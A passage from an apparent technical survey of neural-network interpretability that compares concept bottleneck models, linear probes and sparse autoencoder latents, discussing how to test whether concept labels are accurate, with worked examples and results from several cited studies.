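However, good accuracy is weak evidence that the concept names mean anything. If there are about as many concepts as entries in the activation, a linear classifier can recover the activation from the scores. Three random directions would be enough for the three-number activation in the first section. The classifier could then make the same predictions as before, whatever the directions are called.

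De Santis and colleagues therefore compare CBMs at the same *number of contributing concepts* (NCC), the average number of concepts needed to cover 95% of the total contribution to a class score. If five concepts contribute 5, 3, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in absolute value, the total is 10 and the first three cover 96%, so the NCC is 3.

They also built their own model, M-CBM, from the concepts of an existing image classifier:

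1. A sparse autoencoder learns a code for the classifier's activations, and latents that hardly affect its performance are removed.
2. GPT-4.1 names each remaining latent after looking at ten images that activate it and ten that do not.
3. GPT-4.1 then marks whether the named concept is present in each of up to 1,000 images.
4. These labels train a new row of probes, followed by a sparse linear classifier.

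The third step is the main difference from *Discover-then-Name*. De Santis and colleagues treat a latent's name as only a hypothesis about what the latent represents, so they train a new detector for the named concept instead of using the latent directly. The labels for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost about $370.

The accuracies below are for an NCC of 5:

| Model | Bird species | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
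|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

The method in the last row uses a transformer version of CLIP because it depends on CLIP's link between images and words. Its weak results on birds and lesions may partly reflect what CLIP learned about those subjects.

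De Santis and colleagues then replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and repeated the labelling and training. With three to five contributing concepts, M-CBM was more accurate using real concepts than random phrases. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate. Even with few contributing concepts, accuracy with random phrases was well above chance, so a short explanation limits leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

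### FaCT: contributions that add up

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and passes only the reconstructed activation to the later layers, so the reconstruction error cannot influence the decision. Those later layers are still a deep network, so the class scores are not a simple weighted sum of concepts, unlike in other CBMs. FaCT addresses this with a special kind of layer called B-cos.

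A B-cos neuron with a weight vector w of length 1 computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

With B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and the input x = (3, 4), the dot product is 5. The two vectors point the same way, so the cosine is 1 and the output is also 5. For this input, the neuron acts like a linear one with weights (0.6, 0.8), and the two entries of x contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to the output. A different input may have a smaller cosine with w, which shrinks both weights by the same factor.

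Each B-cos layer thus multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on the input. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives a single matrix for the whole stretch of network. The layers have no offsets, which would add amounts that belong to no part of the input. For the same reason, FaCT removes the offsets from its TopK autoencoder. The autoencoder's non-linearity only keeps values or sets them to zero, so it amounts to multiplying by 1 or 0. Two exact sums follow:

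class score = sum of the contributions of all concepts

concept activation = sum of the contributions of all pixels

In one photograph of a school bus, a "yellow" concept from an early layer contributed 4.3% of the class score. The same calculation works between layers, so an early "curve" concept can account for part of a later "wheel" concept.

A concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose the two input entries in the example above are the amounts of two concepts. The second contributes 3.2 of the output of 5. Without it, the input is (3, 0), the dot product is 1.8 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.08. Removing the concept lowers the output by 3.92 rather than 3.2, because it also reduces the weight on the other concept.

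Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore ran a deletion test. They removed concepts from the most to the least important and recorded how quickly the class score and the accuracy fell. Ranking concepts by contribution produced a faster fall than two common alternatives, especially in earlier layers. One was saliency, which uses gradients. The other was Sobol indices, which estimate importance by changing many concepts at random. The comparison with Sobol indices is a little unfair, because the large dictionary left computing time for only 4 rounds of sampling instead of the usual 32. (Even that took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.)

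The test also revealed a few early-layer concepts that were active in every image, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. The researchers suspect that these concepts store the average activation, which is necessary for reconstruction but does not help explain any particular image. The contributions still gave the best ranking when these concepts were exempt from deletion.

On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy relative to the same B-cos network without the autoencoder, in every network and layer reported. This comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by switching from an ordinary network to B-cos layers. The extra computing time was small. DenseNet-121, for example, took at most 112 seconds for 50,000 images instead of 104.

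### Whether FaCT's concepts make sense to people

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, to check whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels that activate the concept. The consistency score is the mean cosine similarity between these averages for different images, minus the value for random pixel maps. In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the network's individual channels.

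In a user study, 38 volunteers also rated how interpretable concepts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The study used 100 early-layer and 100 late-layer concepts from FaCT, with 30 early and 30 late channels of the B-cos network as a baseline. Each concept came with the ten images that activated it most. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the channels in both layers. Every participant's ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the consistency score.

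As a control, some participants saw the FaCT concepts with maps of the contributing pixels, and others saw the same concepts without them. The maps helped most with early-layer concepts, raising their ratings by about half a point on average. A concept for upward curves gained 2.5 points because people could hardly guess it from whole photographs.

The evidence for the maps is weaker than the evidence against the channels. The published chart of the control comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps. With about four people rating each version, some of those low scores must have been due to chance, and a new group would tend to rate the same concepts higher even if the maps did nothing. The study also measured whether people felt that a concept was interpretable, but didn't test whether they could use it to predict a decision. Individual channels are an easy baseline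 to beat, so the ratings don't show whether people would prefer FaCT's concepts to CRAFT's or to a labelled probe.

### Explaining a new model

A CBM or FaCT makes its decision through its concepts by construction, so there is no need to test whether the class predictor uses them. This is an advantage for someone who can choose which model to deploy. It is less useful for someone who needs to know why an existing classifier made a particular mistake, because the explanation describes a different model. On the bird photographs, M-CBM was 3 percentage points less accurate than the classifier it came from, so the two must disagree on at least 3% of the images. They could disagree on many more, since they may make different mistakes, and even when they predict the same class, they may reach it in different ways.

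The bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that the concepts' names are accurate. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from their vocabulary, two bridge concepts were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead. An automatic tool gave the name "flexible" to a FaCT concept that responded to people's limbs. M-CBM's probes are trained on GPT-4.1's labels, which agreed with human labels of bird attributes only 69% of the time, although the human labels were noisy too. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that a CBM's last layer is interpretable but the part that detects the concepts remains a black box. A probe for "black wings" could respond to the sky behind the bird, and the concepts' contributions would still add up to the class score.

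## Does a probe or a latent mean what its label says?

Probes and latents can both have the wrong label. A probe has its label before training starts, but training may find a direction for something else. A latent already has a definite activation pattern when a person or a language model names it, and the name may not fit that pattern.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 news articles contain sports statistics. Many digits appear in 95 of these articles and in 135 of the other 900. A direction that detects only digits then finds 95% of the articles with sports statistics and correctly rejects 85% of the others. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, it would be 90% accurate, and an engineer would probably accept it as a probe for "sports statistics".

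### Probes trained without the concept

To show how far accuracy can mislead, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on images that didn't contain the concept at all. For "horse", the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horses.
3. Train a new probe to separate these false positives from the 50 horseless images in step 1.
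4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

These are the probes from the second section that reached 74% accuracy across the 148 concepts in ResNet-50, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. The researchers call these probes' directions *false-positive CAVs*. The false-positive and ordinary directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms.

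Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept, such as roads and vegetation for "car". Their experiment proves that a probe can score well even when none of its training images contain the concept. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary probes learn, because they used the ordinary probe to choose the new probe's training images. The ordinary probe already separates the two sets in step 3 perfectly, so a new probe trained on them would tend to resemble it, whatever the ordinary probe had learned. False positives can also share real features of the concept, as with "dog", where they pointed to features of animals in general.

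### Changing the background

The researchers also replaced the background of each test image with a random image that didn't contain the concept, and they called accuracy on these new images *hard accuracy*. A probe that relies on pasture to detect horses should fail this test. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. This is the study's best evidence that probes rely on the scene around an object.

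A second measure, the *segmentation score*, uses the fact that a linear probe's output is a sum over image positions. The score is the share of the positive contributions that come from inside the object's outline. The table compares several ways of training the probe:

| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence from inside the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
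| Ordinary, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Outline | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Outline, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Ordinary and outline averaged, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

A pooled probe adds up each channel over all positions, so a feature has the same weight wherever it appears in the image. Ordinary probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor photo. Pooling made this much less common. An outline probe learns to predict which positions the object covers. It relies less on the background but needs an outline for every training image, and it tends to pick up textures. For "car", it responded to shiny metal, while the ordinary probe responded more to wheels and road.

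None of the designs got above 61% with new backgrounds. The test itself may cause part of the drop, since an object in front of an unrelated scene is unusual input for the network. Some of the objects also covered as little as 1% of the picture.

The difference of means did worst. It was the better choice in the second section for measuring a concept's effect, but that recommendation assumed that examples with and without the concept were otherwise similar. If 99 of 100 horse photos show grass, the one photo without grass hardly changes the mean, whereas a trained probe can adjust its boundary to fit it. So ordinary probes became more accurate with more examples, up to 250 per concept, but the difference of means did not.

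The study's third measure, *augmentation robustness*, is less useful. The score is higher when the probe's direction aligns less with the change in activation caused by flipping an image, adding noise or replacing the background. The ordinary probe scored 0.94 out of 1 for new backgrounds. But a random direction would score about 0.997, because in a space with 100,352 dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change.

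The probes captured something of their concepts. Moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the scores of ImageNet's dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. This difference disappeared in some late layers, though the researchers suspect that probes there still separate the images well. They advise against choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone.

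### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang warned about probe accuracy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that predict properties of words, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Club" might always have label 7, and "quarter" label 2. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

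*Selectivity* is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on a control task with random labels. If a probe does almost as well on the control task, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the network, because the probe may have learned the task by itself. Probes with a hidden layer were often much less selective than linear probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear ones.

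Control tasks would not reveal that the digit detector is mislabeled, though. Digits are a real pattern in news articles, and a probe that detects them could fail completely on random labels and so have high selectivity despite its wrong name.

### Scoring the name of a latent

The third section described how one language model can name a latent and another can test whether the name predicts the latent's activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. GPT-4o-mini was given only the latent's name and 100 texts, and had to pick out the texts that activate the latent. Fifty of the texts activated it at various strengths, and the other fifty were random texts that didn't.

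The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. Latents from a fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90. In a variant called *fuzzing*, the judge receives texts with some words marked and predicts whether those words activate the latent. In *simulation*, the judge predicts how strong each activation is, and the score is the correlation with the real values.

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) applied the test to images and checked it on concepts with known names. They trained linear probes for attributes of synthetic faces and had a vision-language model name each direction from example images. The generated names predicted the probes' outputs with an F1 score of 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the true names. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. The test therefore gives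 correct names a high score, and these probes mostly detected the attributes they were labeled with. However, synthetic faces may have fewer misleading co-occurring features than ordinary photographs.

Names for SAE latents were less accurate, with F1 scores of about 60–71% in most settings, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depended considerably on the examples used to choose the names. Meissen and colleagues describe a latent that represents pale staining in tissue samples but may activate most strongly on empty slides, which are technically pale. Someone who saw only those slides would choose the wrong name. For tissue images, the score was 63.6% when the model saw the most extreme examples and 69.9% when the examples came from above the 40th percentile of positive activations. On synthetic faces, however, examples with strong activations gave better names. Adding random counterexamples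 helped on all three image collections.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the names and also scored them. If it gets a medical term wrong in both steps, the name could score well and still mislead a pathologist.

### Latents that miss part of their concept

A latent for a general concept can have a good label and still not activate on some examples of that concept because a more specific latent covers them. This is called *feature absorption*.

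The cause is the sparsity pressure described in the third section, which favours using a single latent for concepts that occur together. Suppose "sports" is the direction (1, 0) and "ice hockey" adds (0, 1). A hockey report then has the activation (1, 1), which one latent along (0.71, 0.71) can reconstruct without the "sports" latent. The "sports" latent therefore activates on football but not on ice hockey.

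*A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced this in a toy example where a specific feature appeared only together with a general one. The SAE learned the general feature's direction perfectly, but its encoder left that feature's latent inactive whenever the specific feature was present. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes how a latent for words that start with S might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

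The usual name test can easily miss such gaps. If 1% of the articles that don't activate the "sports" latent are about ice hockey, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including one. If it does include one, that article would lower the name's score by only one point out of 100.

Researchers use a linear probe as a reference to find gaps in a latent. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a benchmark that looks for words the probe classifies correctly but the main latents miss. If another latent activates on such a word and its direction agrees with the probe's, the benchmark counts the word as absorbed. In the worked example in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), 3 absorbed cases out of 10 give a rate of 30%. The benchmark's results suggest that sparser codes have more absorption. This check needs labelled examples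 of the concept, so it can't find gaps in latents for concepts that nobody has labelled.

### Good scores from random networks

A label can also be accurate without being evidence of what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, the latents' labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

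A latent's label can be correct but describe the text rather than anything the network learned, because even a random network can preserve structure in the text. For example, the word "goal" enters the network as the same vector each time, so an SAE can learn a latent correctly labeled "the word 'goal'" even if the network's weights are random. Heap and colleagues distinguished trained from random networks by measuring how widely each latent's activation spread over different words. Latents covered more varied words in deeper layers of trained networks, but stayed tied to one or a few words in random networks.

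Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted the SAE. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction throughout training. The names of this version's latents scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the unrestricted SAE.

This limit still leaves a direction considerable freedom. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in the language model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Stricter limits gave worse results. When the encoder's rows stayed completely random, only about 30% of the latents had names that scored above 0.7. In a similar comparison with JumpReLU, the share of variance the SAE reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.60.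 A high average name score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the network's own concepts, but training does improve the latents.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all common ones. A label for a latent that matched none of the known directions would describe a direction that the artificial data did not contain.

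### Testing image latents against human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared latents with human labels for images. They trained SAEs on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, using the CUB bird photographs with their 312 attributes and the COCO photographs with 80 kinds of object.

An SAE may split one labelled concept among several latents, so the researchers matched each label to a group of up to three latents. Suppose 60 images contain horses, and a latent is active in 40 images, 30 of which contain horses. Its F1 score for "horse" is 0.60. If a second latent is active in 20 of the remaining horse images and nowhere else, the two together cover 50 horse images and 10 images without horses, and F1 rises to 0.83. The method adds latents until the score stops improving or the group reaches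 three.

A group counts as active if any of its latents is active. This works when different latents cover different kinds of horse, but not when "striped" and "belly" are separate latents that represent a striped belly only if both are active.

Larger dictionaries also produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They then tested the matches on pairs of images that differed in one attribute. For instance, an image-editing model changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After automatic and human checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs remained.

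For the birds, the latents for the new attribute should become active and those for the old one inactive. If the "spotted" group turns on in 40% of the pairs and off in 10%, the net change is +0.3. If the net change for "solid" is −0.2, the score is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. For COCO, the score depends only on the removed object.

This score fell to almost zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, as it should. Several earlier measures failed the same check. One measured how similar the images that activate a latent are, and it hardly distinguished trained from untrained SAEs. Another, based on whether neighbouring images stay neighbours in the code, was higher for untrained SAEs than for trained ones.

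The edits also revealed errors that matching alone would have missed. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird vectors, the match with human labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. In larger dictionaries, more of the matched latents evidently responded to something correlated with the attribute rather than to the attribute itself. A latent matched to "sports ball" had the same fault as a horse probe that detects pasture. The four images that most activated it all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball.

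The edit test is itself noisy. Latents for attributes that the edit should have left alone changed in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on the birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is a lot for an edit to one body part. Some of that 21% may come from faulty edits, since a blind recheck rejected about 11% of a sample of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

### Testing image latents without human labels

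Few datasets have human attribute labels, so *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the simulation test to images. Each image was divided into a 4 × 4 grid, and a vision-language model captioned each square. A language model named a latent from the captions and activations of five images, then predicted the latent's activation on the squares of ten others. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

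Across 27 combinations of SAE, image network and dataset, the SAEs explained 89–99% of the variance in the activations, but the average name score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction didn't guarantee names that predict the activations, though many of these codes were not sparse in the usual sense. The TopK SAEs, which scored lowest, kept 20% of their 12,288 latents active, or about 2,460 at each image position, and the ReLU SAEs kept about half active. SAEs limited to about 100 active latents scored 0.28–0.43.

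A low score may also result from incomplete captions, because a latent for a subtle texture is unlikely to score well if the caption omits the texture. The captions did carry some information, since shuffling them lowered the score for one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01.

People also did the same task. The 16 participants with usable answers studied two latents, one for branches and one for water. Their scores on individual images correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with only 14 images the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Both concepts were also easy to recognise, so the study is weak evidence of how well the automatic score works for obscure latents. Across the 27 combinations, the name score had no strong correlation with any of the standard SAE measures, so a researcher can't replace the name test with a measure that is easier to compute, such as reconstruction error.

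### Which error is easier to detect?

A wrong name is usually easier to detect on a latent than on a probe, because the standard test for a latent takes its positive examples from inputs that activate it, while the test for a probe takes them from inputs that have the label.

In the news example, the digit detector was 90% accurate as a probe for "sports statistics". Suppose an SAE learns a latent with the same direction, and someone gives it the same name. The latent is active for 230 articles, but only 95 contain sports statistics. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive articles, a judge who applied the name perfectly would be right about only 21 of the active ones and score about 70% overall. Most of the mistakes would be on documents such as company accounts, which would suggest a better name. The test only exposes these mistakes if the active articles are sampled from the whole range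 of activation, since the top 50 might all be league tables.

An engineer can run the same test on a probe by collecting inputs that activate it and asking someone who hasn't seen the label what they have in common. If the person answers "lots of numbers" and the label is something else, the label is wrong. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers rarely examine supervised directions this way, because they already believe they know what the directions mean.

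Gaps are harder to detect in a latent than in a probe. Noticing that the "sports" latent misses ice hockey requires hockey articles labelled as sports, which a probe's test set would normally include.

When a concept nearly always appears with something else, as balls do with tennis courts, neither kind of sampling will separate the two reliably. The engineer has to change one while keeping the other, for example by removing the ball from the picture, and then check whether the "sports ball" direction still responds.

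## Do probes and codes recover the same concepts?

Suppose an engineer trains a probe for "striped" and an SAE on the same activations, and none of the SAE's directions resembles the probe's. The SAE may have missed the concept or split it into "zebra", "tiger" and "striped shirt". To tell these cases apart, the engineer has to compare the probe's direction with groups of SAE directions as well as single ones.

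### Concept cones

Rocchi and colleagues compare concept bottleneck models (CBMs) and SAEs through the vectors that their directions can build from non-negative amounts. These vectors form the *concept cone* of a dictionary:

cone(D) = all sums α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_m d_m with every α_j ≥ 0

The cone of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane in which neither entry is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −0.75).

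For the reference, Rocchi and colleagues take each row v_i of a CBM's concept layer as the direction of a labelled concept. They then look for a few SAE directions that rebuild it, by choosing non-negative amounts that minimise

‖v_i − (α₁d₁ + … + α_m d_m)‖² + λ(α₁ + … + α_m)

Their main measures are:

- *Coverage:* Σ‖v̂_i‖² / Σ‖v_i‖², where v̂_i is the rebuilt version of v_i. A value near 1 means that the SAE's cone contains nearly all of the supervised directions.
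- *Geometric alignment:* (1/m) Σ_j max_i |corr(d_j, v_i)|. This takes each SAE direction's correlation with its best supervised match and averages over the SAE's m directions.
- *Activation alignment:* (1/m) Σ_j max_i |corr(z_j, c_i)|. This does the same for the amounts z_j and the concept scores c_i across the dataset, so it compares which inputs activate them.
- *R²:* 1 − ‖C − Ĉ‖² / ‖C − C̄‖², where C contains the supervised scores, C̄ their averages and Ĉ the best linear prediction of them from the SAE's codes.

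Both alignment measures average over all latents, including those for unlabelled concepts. If 168 of 4,096 latents matched 168 labelled concepts perfectly and the rest matched nothing, the alignment would be only 0.04. A low value is therefore weak evidence that the SAE missed the labelled concepts.

### Trained and random SAEs

Rocchi and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT) and DINOv2 on ImageNet and the CUB bird photographs. Their SAEs had twice as many latents as the activation had entries, and about 0.5% of the latents were active. For comparison, they also measured SAEs of the same size with random weights. Each table cell gives the result for the trained SAE first and the random one second, and the last column averages the two alignment measures.

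| Network and dataset | Coverage | R² | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.10 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.13 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| ViT, CUB | 0.20 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.10 |

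The trained SAEs predict the supervised scores better in every case, but the random SAEs always have higher coverage. Rocchi and colleagues attribute the higher coverage to the wider spread of random directions. For example, three directions at equal angles, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), can be combined in non-negative amounts to make any vector in the plane, but three directions within one quarter of the plane can't, even if each stands for a real concept.

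The effect is also strong in high-dimensional spaces. By Wendel's theorem, 2d random directions in d dimensions have a 50% chance of being able to build every possible vector when combined in nonnegative amounts. The SAEs in the table have this ratio of directions to dimensions, and the chance quickly approaches 100% with larger dictionaries. The penalty on the amounts probably keeps the measured coverage of random SAEs below 1.

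A trained SAE can also lose coverage without missing any concept, because a CBM uses its directions to detect concepts, while an SAE adds its directions together to reconstruct activations. In the earlier example, the vector (1, −0.75) detects "cat". An SAE with the correct directions, (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", can't reproduce that vector's negative entry. The closest nonnegative combination of its directions is (1, 0), so coverage is 1/1.56 = 0.64 even though the SAE has learned "cat" perfectly. Coverage is therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE has found the labelled concepts.

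R² is more informative, at least on ImageNet. On CUB, even a random SAE reaches 0.85 with ResNet-50, and a trained SAE predicts the scores of a *randomly initialised* CBM with an R² of 0.71, so much of the CUB result must come from general information in the activations.

The ImageNet reference also has weaknesses. A vision-language model supplied its 3,545 concepts, and a majority vote gave every image in a class the same concept labels. An SAE that preserves class information will therefore predict many of the concept scores, whether or not it represents the individual concepts.

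### High R² without matching latents

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the trained SAE has an R² of 0.71 but an alignment of only 0.21. Both can be true if the SAE divides the same information differently.

Suppose 10% of images show stripes, and the SAE has ten latents for zebras, tigers, striped shirts and so on. Each is active in 1% of images, and no two are active in the same image. The sum of the ten latents matches "striped" exactly, so R² is 1. But each latent is active in just a tenth of the striped images, and its correlation with "striped" is 0.30. Rocchi and colleagues prove that this correlation can be arbitrarily small while R² stays at 1.

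In this example, the probe's result and the SAE's are both correct. The probe finds one general concept and the SAE finds ten specific ones, so someone using the SAE to study stripes has to recognise that the ten belong together.

### Sparsity, dictionary size and layer

Larger dictionaries divide the information more finely. These are the results for TopK SAEs on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, with about 0.5% of latents active:

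| Latents | Coverage | R² | Geometric alignment | Activation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 8,192 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Rocchi and colleagues recommend about twice as many latents as activation entries (the second row) because they see little gain in coverage beyond that size, but in their own results coverage rises from 0.17 to 0.94. A larger dictionary also gives the regression more inputs, which can raise R² by itself. On CUB, R² reaches 1.00 with 8,192 latents, but the dataset has only 11,788 photographs, so a regression on that many latents can fit almost any target.

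Allowing more active latents has a similar effect. With 8,192 latents, raising the number of active latents from about 10 to about 410 increased coverage from 0.05 to 0.97, but R² only from 0.74 to 0.78. Geometric alignment fell slightly, from 0.12 to 0.10.

The type of SAE mattered less for R². On CUB with ResNet-50, five of the six types scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, scored 0.69. Coverage ranged from 0.25 for TopK to 0.73 for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. Rocchi and colleagues count this in favour of ReLU and JumpReLU, but a random SAE reaches a coverage of 0.65 here, and the types were not all equally sparse.

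Agreement between the probe and the SAE varied widely with depth. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, R² was 0.18 after the first group of layers and 0.78 after the last.

### Networks trained on board games

Board games offer a better reference because a program can compute the true state of the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models trained to continue lists of chess or Othello moves. Neither model received the board as input, but the chess model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, which suggests that it tracked the pieces.

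The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs per game and compared the latents with properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these properties, one for each kind of piece on each square. For each property, the researchers found the single latent that best detected it. They also collected every latent that correctly indicated the property at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games, and predicted the property in 1,000 new games whenever any of those latents was active.

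| F1 score of the best result | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latent for each property | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Reliable latents combined | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Reliable latents combined, random network | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Single latents do badly partly because many respond to situations narrower than the property being tested. For example, a latent that is active for a common opening position reliably indicates a knight on f3, but it is inactive on other boards that have one. Combining such latents recovers most of the board. The size of the gain is only approximate because the first row averages over properties and the second over boards. The near-zero scores for a random network show that the result depends on what the models learned.

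The SAEs still fall short of the probes, especially in chess. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the SAEs don't capture all the information in the activations, though a better rule for combining latents might close part of the gap. But some latents represented more than which piece is on which square. One was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, also compared the two methods on an Othello model and preferred SAEs, whose heatmaps of the board showed clearer patterns of edges and central tiles. But the heatmaps are hard to compare, because those for SAEs show how often a tile appears among the best latents, while those for probes show the number of neurons whose weights resemble the probe's. Neither measures how much of the board a method recovers. Du and colleagues also found latents for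 tiles that can no longer be flipped, but these varied with the random seed, and the researchers acknowledge that they may instead detect arrangements of edges and corners.

### Why two SAEs can disagree

Even two SAEs trained on the same activations can recover different concepts. Many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, so there is no unique best one by reconstruction error. Researchers call this problem *non-identifiability*.

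For example, reversing the three directions at equal angles gives a second set: (−1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). Either set can rebuild every activation in the plane with at most two active latents. But the closest match between the sets has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and researchers usually require at least 0.7 to count two latents as the same, so by that standard the two dictionaries share no latents.

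Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They counted a pair as shared if both the encoder rows and the dictionary directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents for the small language model Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

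Some of these unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated place names in legal citations, and its label scored 0.85 in a test like those in the previous section. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable concepts that another would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be read as the list of features the model uses.

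Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found higher overlap in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent of one SAE had a match in the other 95. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The higher overlap may be due to the smaller dictionary (16,384 latents) and to a looser matching rule, which compared only the dictionary directions.

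Removing a set of recurring latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often, and their labels tended to describe word fragments or punctuation.

Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents were still unstable. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. JumpReLU was a better compromise, with 3% unstable latents and 88% of the variance explained.

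Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether unstable latents are errors or different descriptions of the same thing. In artificial data, they placed 80 known features throughout a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs found the plane, but each run divided it differently, as with the two sets of three directions.

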